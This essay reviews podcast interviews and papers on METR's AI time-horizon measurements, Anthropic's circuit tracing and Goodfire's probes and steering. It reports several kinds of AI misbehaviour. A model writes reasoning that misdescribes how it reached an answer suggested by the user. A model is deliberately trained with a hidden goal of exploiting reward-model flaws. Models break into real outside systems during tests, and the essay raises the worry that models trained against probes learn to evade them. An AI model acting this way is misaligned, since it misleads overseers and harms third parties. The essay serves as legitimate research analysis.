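METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Joel Becker told Latent Space that it looks at what models can do, what they tend to do (their "propensities"), and how either could lead to disaster. A METR presentation from 2023 included an imaginary graph of dangerous capability rising over time. Its vertical axis had no unit, and the time horizon later provided one.

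METR begins with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, about 170 in the version Becker discussed. In one of the easiest, the model uses the names of four files to pick the one most likely to contain passwords. The hardest take a person 20 or 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours.

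An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = sigmoid(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the predicted success rate is 50%. If H is four hours and β is 0.7, the predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

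These time horizons are averages over rather uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Like swyx's story points, the four hours measure the size of the task, not how long the model runs. swyx asked why METR had never published a second chart showing how long the models take. Becker said METR would first need to define success for such a chart, and that the time horizon might be easier to explain if people imagined the model finishing in zero minutes. In practice, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run also proves little, because the agent might have spent three hours, as swyx put it, "doing absolute bullshit".

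Becker thought people were right to worry about how METR chose the tasks. Its staff wrote some, and outsiders supplied others for a bounty. METR prefers tasks that a computer can grade. Few of the tasks need vision, and Becker expected much shorter horizons on those that do. A skilled person with no background in the project must also be able to finish the task, which "rules out a lot of real work". METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the code.

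### Seven months or four

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but more recent models suggested something closer to four. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. With a doubling time of d months, a horizon of H grows after m months to

H × 2^(m/d)

A four-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months grows to about 13 hours after one year and 43 after two. If it doubles every four months, it grows to 32 hours after one year and 256 after two.

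Becker had believed that time horizons were doubling every seven months. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out with a horizon of just under five hours, swyx told him it had broken his trend line. Becker accepted that the result counted against his view, but didn't want to conclude too much from one release. The jump might partly reflect how hard METR's tasks of that length happened to be.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some reason for that caution. Its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

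METR's time horizon estimates have also become less precise as models have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

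The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's latest update is from 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from new tasks, some far longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evals, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the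 newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

Critics think the chart misleads people about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80%-reliability time horizons extrapolated from it are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses horizons inferred from another capability index, not METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But Becker had told swyx to expect a gap in this direction, because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

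Becker also described research on what might slow the trend. Researchers need computing power both to discover better algorithms and to train models. If growth in computing power halves, both sources of progress might halve, and the doubling time would go from seven months to fourteen. The time horizon would then take about 75 months instead of 38 to grow from four hours to a working month of 167 hours. He gave many caveats, chiefly that AI itself might speed up the research.

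### The developer trial

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

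Fanelli asked whether newer models would change the result. Becker said METR was repeating the trial, but this had become much harder. Developers no longer wanted to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, and the tasks they held back were probably the ones where it helped most. They had also begun running several agents on different tasks at once, which makes it hard to time any one task. Becker still distrusted large estimates of speed-up. People now do projects they would never have started without AI, and the speed-up on those is in a sense infinite, but they had skipped them before because they weren't worth much.

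METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a different design. METR gives everyone the same task, making a training script run faster, and assigns each person one of two models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids asking people to give up AI or letting them choose the task, but the result compares only two models on one task and doesn't show how either compares with working unaided.

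Becker's ideal experiment would assign whole companies to use AI or not and compare their profits. swyx replied that "basically no one is stopping to do science except for you guys". He agreed that randomized trials were best, but thought that if enough people could feel the benefit, it wasn't worth slowing down to prove it. He contrasted AI tools with a new food, which would need safety testing before the public ate it, and said "it's just software guys. Let's just ship it."

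This is sensible for a company choosing a coding tool, because it can switch back. But METR's trial gives some reason for doubt, because the developers in it broadly agreed, wrongly, that AI was speeding up their own work.

### Whether the next model is safe

Becker agreed with swyx that intuition counts as evidence, and said he relied on it when judging how dangerous models are. He didn't think current models were catastrophically dangerous, mainly for two reasons. When he read records of what they did, they sometimes wasted resources and made obvious mistakes, which he called "derpy". And slightly weaker models had been in wide use for six months without causing great harm, so it would be surprising if the next small improvement did.

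swyx didn't accept the second reason. If several abilities can combine into a new one, he said, progress might be discontinuous, and a safe last model shows little about the next. Becker conceded that the argument from continuity was flimsy, though he had been surprised at how continuous progress had been so far. swyx found comfort elsewhere. He had just heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, say that he let the company's coding agent do whatever it wanted on his laptop. If lab leaders run their own agents this way, they will suffer from the failures too.

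METR had also given less priority to the threat of models that copy themselves and acquire resources, and more to the threat of models that speed up AI research inside a lab. Becker's main worry was full automation, where models build better models that then build better ones. He couldn't name a time horizon at which this would begin. Even a horizon of a year would leave him unsure, because automating 90% of the work isn't enough if people must still do the rest. For instance, someone has to replace failed processors in the data centre or call the water company when the cooling breaks.

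swyx said that if the loop included making chips, a model might turn the planet into chips. Fanelli thought people would stop it first. "There's no off button," swyx replied. Becker found the outcome hard to predict but couldn't rule out such an explosion in capabilities. swyx's warning seems to conflict with his earlier remark about shipping, unless the earlier remark was about today's tools and the warning was about some later system. Neither he nor Becker said how a company would know it had moved from today's tools to such a system.

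swyx's practical proposal was to stop compressing everything into one number. Researchers should list the ten capabilities that matter and track each separately, so that people could see which were still weak and which were entering the "danger zone". Becker agreed that a single number hides a great deal, but suspected that there would be a secret eleventh capability that seemed obvious only afterwards. swyx answered that computer-security experts revise their top ten every year, and that a list can be useful before it is complete. This seems right, as long as nobody takes ten good results as proof of safety.

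Later evidence has supported Becker's conclusion more than his reasons. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models had been low as of July. Like Becker, METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability also becomes less reassuring with every release. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Newsroom America reports that, according to another METR study that autumn, AI might already have been doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

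Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. These incidents happened in testing and were not catastrophes, so they don't refute Becker, but they support swyx's doubts about judging the next model by the last. They also weaken the comfort he took from Altman's laptop, because the models entered systems belonging to people who weren't running the tests. A list of ten capabilities would surely have included hacking, but the incidents also depended on the models' propensities, which such a list would leave out.

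swyx had told Becker that METR stood out among safety organisations. He had expected more alarm from a group with its connections, and found it balanced: concerned about safety, but willing to say that the danger hadn't arrived. He thought it a big deal that no large lab funded METR, and Becker called an independent source of expertise vital. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report bears this out. It still depends on the labs for access to unreleased models and internal information, however. METR did its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and it discloses at the top of the summary that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

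## Reading and steering a model's internals

Becker judged how dangerous models were partly by reading records of their work. In June 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic told Latent Space that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer, which is a reason for caution about such records. Ameisen, whose name the show spells "Amiesen", trained Anthropic's production models before moving to interpretability.

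### Superposition

In models that recognize images, researchers found single neurons that respond to curves or edges, but most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Ameisen said that a vision model can work with a dozen or so curve detectors, but a language model has to represent information about every city and its streets.

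He and Sapra used an example with two neurons and five concepts. The activity of the two neurons gives coordinates on a plane, and each concept has its own direction, like the spokes of a wheel. The spokes are 72 degrees apart, so activity along one also registers on its two neighbours at about 31% of its strength. The strongest reading still identifies a concept that is present alone, but the readings blur together when several are present. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent most of the time.

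A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. If h is the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one point, a common kind of SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc h)

ĥ = W_dec z

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights. The list z is much longer than h, and TopK keeps only its largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ, so the few active features learn to approximate the original activity. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent, so a person or another model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it most.

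### Tracing one answer

An SAE shows which features were active, but not how one led to another. Circuit tracing adds the connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process information at each word position, with a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts what each perceptron would have put out, and a feature in one layer can contribute to that layer and all later ones:

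a_n = JumpReLU(E_n x_n)

y_n ≈ D_1→n a_1 + D_2→n a_2 + … + D_n→n a_n

Here x_n is the activity that layer n reads, a_n is its list of features, y_n is the perceptron's output, and E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU sets any feature below a threshold to zero.

The substitute is imperfect. With its perceptrons replaced, a small 18-layer model still predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) on half of a set of test prompts, from which the researchers had removed the easy ones. For each prompt they study, they therefore add the missing error back in. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what each position takes from earlier words. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and inside it the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

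influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The researchers draw these influences as a graph that leads from the prompt to one output token. They discard about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth, and group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote Austin. Sapra asked whether the model might just have memorized the sentence. The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is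 hard to explain by memorization alone.

swyx thought this "pretty much disproves" the view that language models are stochastic parrots, systems that only recombine text they have seen. Ameisen disliked the phrase too, but told him that some readers of the same results saw a lot of heuristics mashed together. His caution seems right. The Dallas graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have since found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. *ADAG* also automates the grouping and labelling, which Ameisen had said the field would need.

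A second example surprised Ameisen more. Haiku was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed those features and added one for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". The same change at any other position had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

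Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even a good graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method copies the attention patterns without analysing them.

### Written reasoning and the risks of publishing

Ameisen also described an experiment in which the researchers gave Haiku a problem that required five times the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute internally. They told it that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8. (In radians, it is about 0.76.) The graph showed that the model had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by five, although its written steps presented the number as the result of calculating the cosine. When the researchers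 suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at those.

On the podcast, Ameisen called this "deceptive reasoning" and said the model could "lie". Lindsey and colleagues call it motivated reasoning, which fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that the written steps misdescribe the computation, but not that the model was trying to mislead the user, and the graph doesn't show why the model used the hint.

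Sapra suspected that reinforcement learning had taught the model to go along with users. Ameisen bet a hundred dollars that the behaviour was there before that training. He argued that if a page of mathematics contains the answer, using that answer is a good way to predict the rest of the page.

Reasoning models make the problem larger. Ameisen recalled a joke on his team that interpretability was no longer necessary because the model "just tells you what it's doing". He called the examples of unfaithful reasoning job security. But his method explains one token at a time, so a 6,000-token answer would need 6,000 graphs, which is more than anyone will read.

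swyx then asked whether Anthropic had debated publishing this work at all. The papers would end up in training data, he said, and future models might learn that people were examining them and that they needed to hide. Ameisen accepted the risk. He thought it was worth taking because publication would bring more people into the field, and he expected their number to make a real difference within two years. Anthropic had so far leaned towards publishing, though the question was still a "dinnertime conversation topic".

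He himself gave a harder case, in which colleagues had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting known flaws in reward models, and had challenged other teams to find out what was wrong with it. Their paper describes how to make such a model and how to catch it. Lindsey and colleagues later traced this model and found a feature for the reward-model flaws that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried. When they suppressed the group of features that includes this one, the probability that the model would add a verse about the poem it had just written, one of its telltale habits, fell from about 48% to 12%.

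In that case, the researchers knew what they were looking for. They warn that if a model had an unknown fault, their method would quite likely miss the relevant computation, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

### Goodfire's probes

Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, and Mark Bissell, a member of its technical staff, appeared on Latent Space in February 2026, and swyx announced during the episode that the company had raised $150 million. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's own announcement of the round, gives a valuation of $1.25 billion. The guests had good reason to make the field sound ready for customers, and they ended by asking for more customers, but they were fairly frank about what hadn't worked.

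Much of that concerned probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property in a model's activity. The simplest kind computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the property is present, and w and b are learned. An SAE probe uses the features z in place of the raw activity h. Goodfire first tried SAE probes to detect made-up facts, harmful intent and private information. In many cases, Deng said, probes on raw activity did better, which surprised her because an SAE is supposed to separate concepts cleanly. Sapra pointed out that an SAE might split hallucination into twenty features. Bissell's advice was to train a probe for a behaviour you already know you want to remove.

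Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer, wanted to strip names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages before its AI agents processed them further. Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' details, so it trained the detector on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones. The detector had to work in English and Japanese and mark the exact tokens to remove. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes generalized better from synthetic to real messages than the other probes did. Deng attributed this to the noisy training data.

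The company reports that its SAE probe scored 96% on F1, a measure that counts both missed items and false alarms. Simply prompting the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do the task scored 51%. The probe also cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger commercial models that performed about as well. (Goodfire gives the range as 15 to 500 on its customer page.)

A smaller model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task in the ordinary way was a stronger competitor than prompting. It found as many private items as the SAE probe when the boundaries had to be exact, and more when a partial match was enough. Goodfire admits that a customer should sometimes fine-tune instead. But it makes a good argument that probes are easier to maintain, because a customer can add new ones using few extra resources and without disturbing the old ones.

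Goodfire ran a second model at Rakuten, although Sapra told listeners that reading a model's internals saves you from hosting one as a guard. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B, which works alongside the model that answers customers. This setup still costs much less than using a large model as a judge.

Independent research from 2025 mostly supports Deng's general finding over the Rakuten exception. Goodfire acknowledges that earlier studies usually found SAE probes no better than probes on raw activity, and worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Adding SAE probes to a collection of ordinary methods didn't reliably improve results either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAE research after negative results of its own. Goodfire suggests that its SAE's smaller size and the Japanese text may explain why its result differed. On English text alone, its SAE probes did not beat the ordinary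 ones.

### Steering and prompting

Steering changes the activity while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The direction v might come from an SAE feature, and α sets how strongly to push. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it kept a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge switched on. Ameisen joked that the model would say "four Golden Gate Bridges" if asked for two plus two.

Goodfire's Bissell steered Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, into Generation Z slang live on the show. He asked it to find a bug in a large code base and turned up the slang feature, number 43205, while it worked. Soon it was describing the code base as "massive for real", in its reasoning as well as its answers, and it kept calling its tools. Bissell described the demo as hastily built and fragile. The demo shows that steering can run on a very large model in real time, but nobody measured whether the model had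 become worse at finding bugs. Sapra wasn't sure what anyone would use it for in production.

Deng said that Goodfire's first steering product had not worked as well as prompting and fine-tuning. swyx mentioned a long-running joke that Anthropic had improved Claude's programming by turning down a "bad code" feature. "If it was realistic, it would not be funny," he said. He thought making a model a good legal reasoner this way was "a huge stretch", and Deng agreed that it would take much more sophisticated interventions and breakthroughs in learning algorithms.

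Bissell nevertheless claimed that steering and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its prompt, are essentially equivalent. He cited Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat both as ways to change how probable the model finds a concept, such as a particular persona. In simplified form, their model is

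P(behaviour) = sigmoid(b + kα + cN^(1−d))

N is the number of examples in the prompt, α is the steering strength, and b, k, c and d are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The exponent makes each additional example add less. Suppose b is −4, c is 1 and d is 0.5. Without steering, it takes 16 examples to make the behaviour appear half the time, because the square root of 16 is 4, which cancels b. If steering contributes 2, four examples are enough, so an amount of steering can be converted into a number of examples.

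The formula predicted behaviour well at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out when fitting it. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K2. Several of the researchers have ties to Goodfire. Deng called prompting and steering formally equivalent "in the limit". swyx objected that a prompt affects every layer of the model, while steering usually affects one to three, and Bissell conceded that it depends on how you define steering. The result is compatible with Deng's disappointing first product, because two methods can produce a behaviour equally often while one of them does more damage to the rest of the answer.

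### Precise post-training

Goodfire's larger ambition is to use interpretability during training. Bissell spoke of "surgical edits" and compared reinforcement learning to raising children with only cookies and slaps, without ever telling them what they did wrong. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* has an example in which a model trains on correct arithmetic written in pirate slang. Ordinary training would teach it both the arithmetic and the slang. Goodfire measures how much the training step pushes on each SAE feature:

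push on feature i = average over tokens of z_i × (v_i · g)

where z_i is the feature's activity, v_i its direction and g the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the slang. Deleting the slang directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to represent slang. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this, but it concedes that its current techniques shape only "relatively simple behaviors".

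The independent results on SAEs weaken the stronger claim. If SAE features don't capture a concept cleanly, a developer who rejects the feature labelled "pirate" may leave part of the lesson in place or remove something useful. SAEs trained with labelled examples allow finer steering with less loss of quality, but the developer has to know in advance which concepts matter. Interpretability may well help with tone, length or a known unwanted behaviour, but the evidence doesn't yet support precise control over complex abilities.

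GPT-4o's flattery, the best-known failure, may not have called for interpretability either. Deng had agreed with swyx that Goodfire could have prevented it. But when swyx asked Ameisen about the same case in 2025, he answered, "I don't know that you need interp." Anyone talking to the model could tell something was wrong.

### The U curve and the magical knob

Near the end of the Goodfire interview, swyx described a "very militant safety arm" that wants to blow up data centres and stop AI, as well as a middle ground, and asked whether there was a civil war between them. Deng said that Goodfire had a "grounded" view and wanted models that do what people want, with oversight that keeps working as models become more capable. Bissell said he had found the community "remarkably cohesive", saying he couldn't think of anyone who didn't want to understand models better.

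swyx suggested a "U curve" of attitudes among pessimists. The most extreme want no research at all, he said, while "high agency" doomers expect everyone to die by default but think research could prevent it. The distinction is useful, because it explains why a very worried person might work at a lab. But his picture has no place for people who want to halt or slow AI development through laws and treaties, and who have nothing to do with blowing up data centres. Many of them would welcome more interpretability research. It also leaves out people who accept that AI will keep advancing and work on testing it or regulating it.

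Bissell's answer leaves out a disagreement in his own field about whether to train models on what interpretability researchers find. If developers train a model against a probe, it may learn to evade the probe while the bad behaviour continues, and the developers would then lose a tool they needed to check the finished model. This worry did not come up on the podcast, but Goodfire discusses it at length in its essay. Goodfire reports one method in which the probe kept working after training, and proposes using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing, but calls all such solutions hypothetical. It also acknowledges a fear, likewise not raised on the podcast, that interpretability could speed up AI systems that improve themselves.

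Discussing weak-to-strong generalization, Bissell said people currently trust even the strongest models as "reasonably aligned", so the models can help study one another, though he added that he was out of his depth on some of this. The break-ins that labs disclosed later that year make his assumption about the models' alignment harder to accept.

swyx's closing pitch was to builders whose product almost works. Perhaps they need "a magical knob", he said, and Goodfire makes the knob. The offer is much easier to test than Deng's aim of models that do what people want. A company can turn the knob, run its own evals and go back to prompting if the results are worse. Someone who relies on the same tools to control a powerful model also has to know what happens in situations that nobody has tested. And Goodfire's best-documented product in use, the Rakuten detector, doesn't turn anything: it reads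 one model's activity to decide what another model may see.
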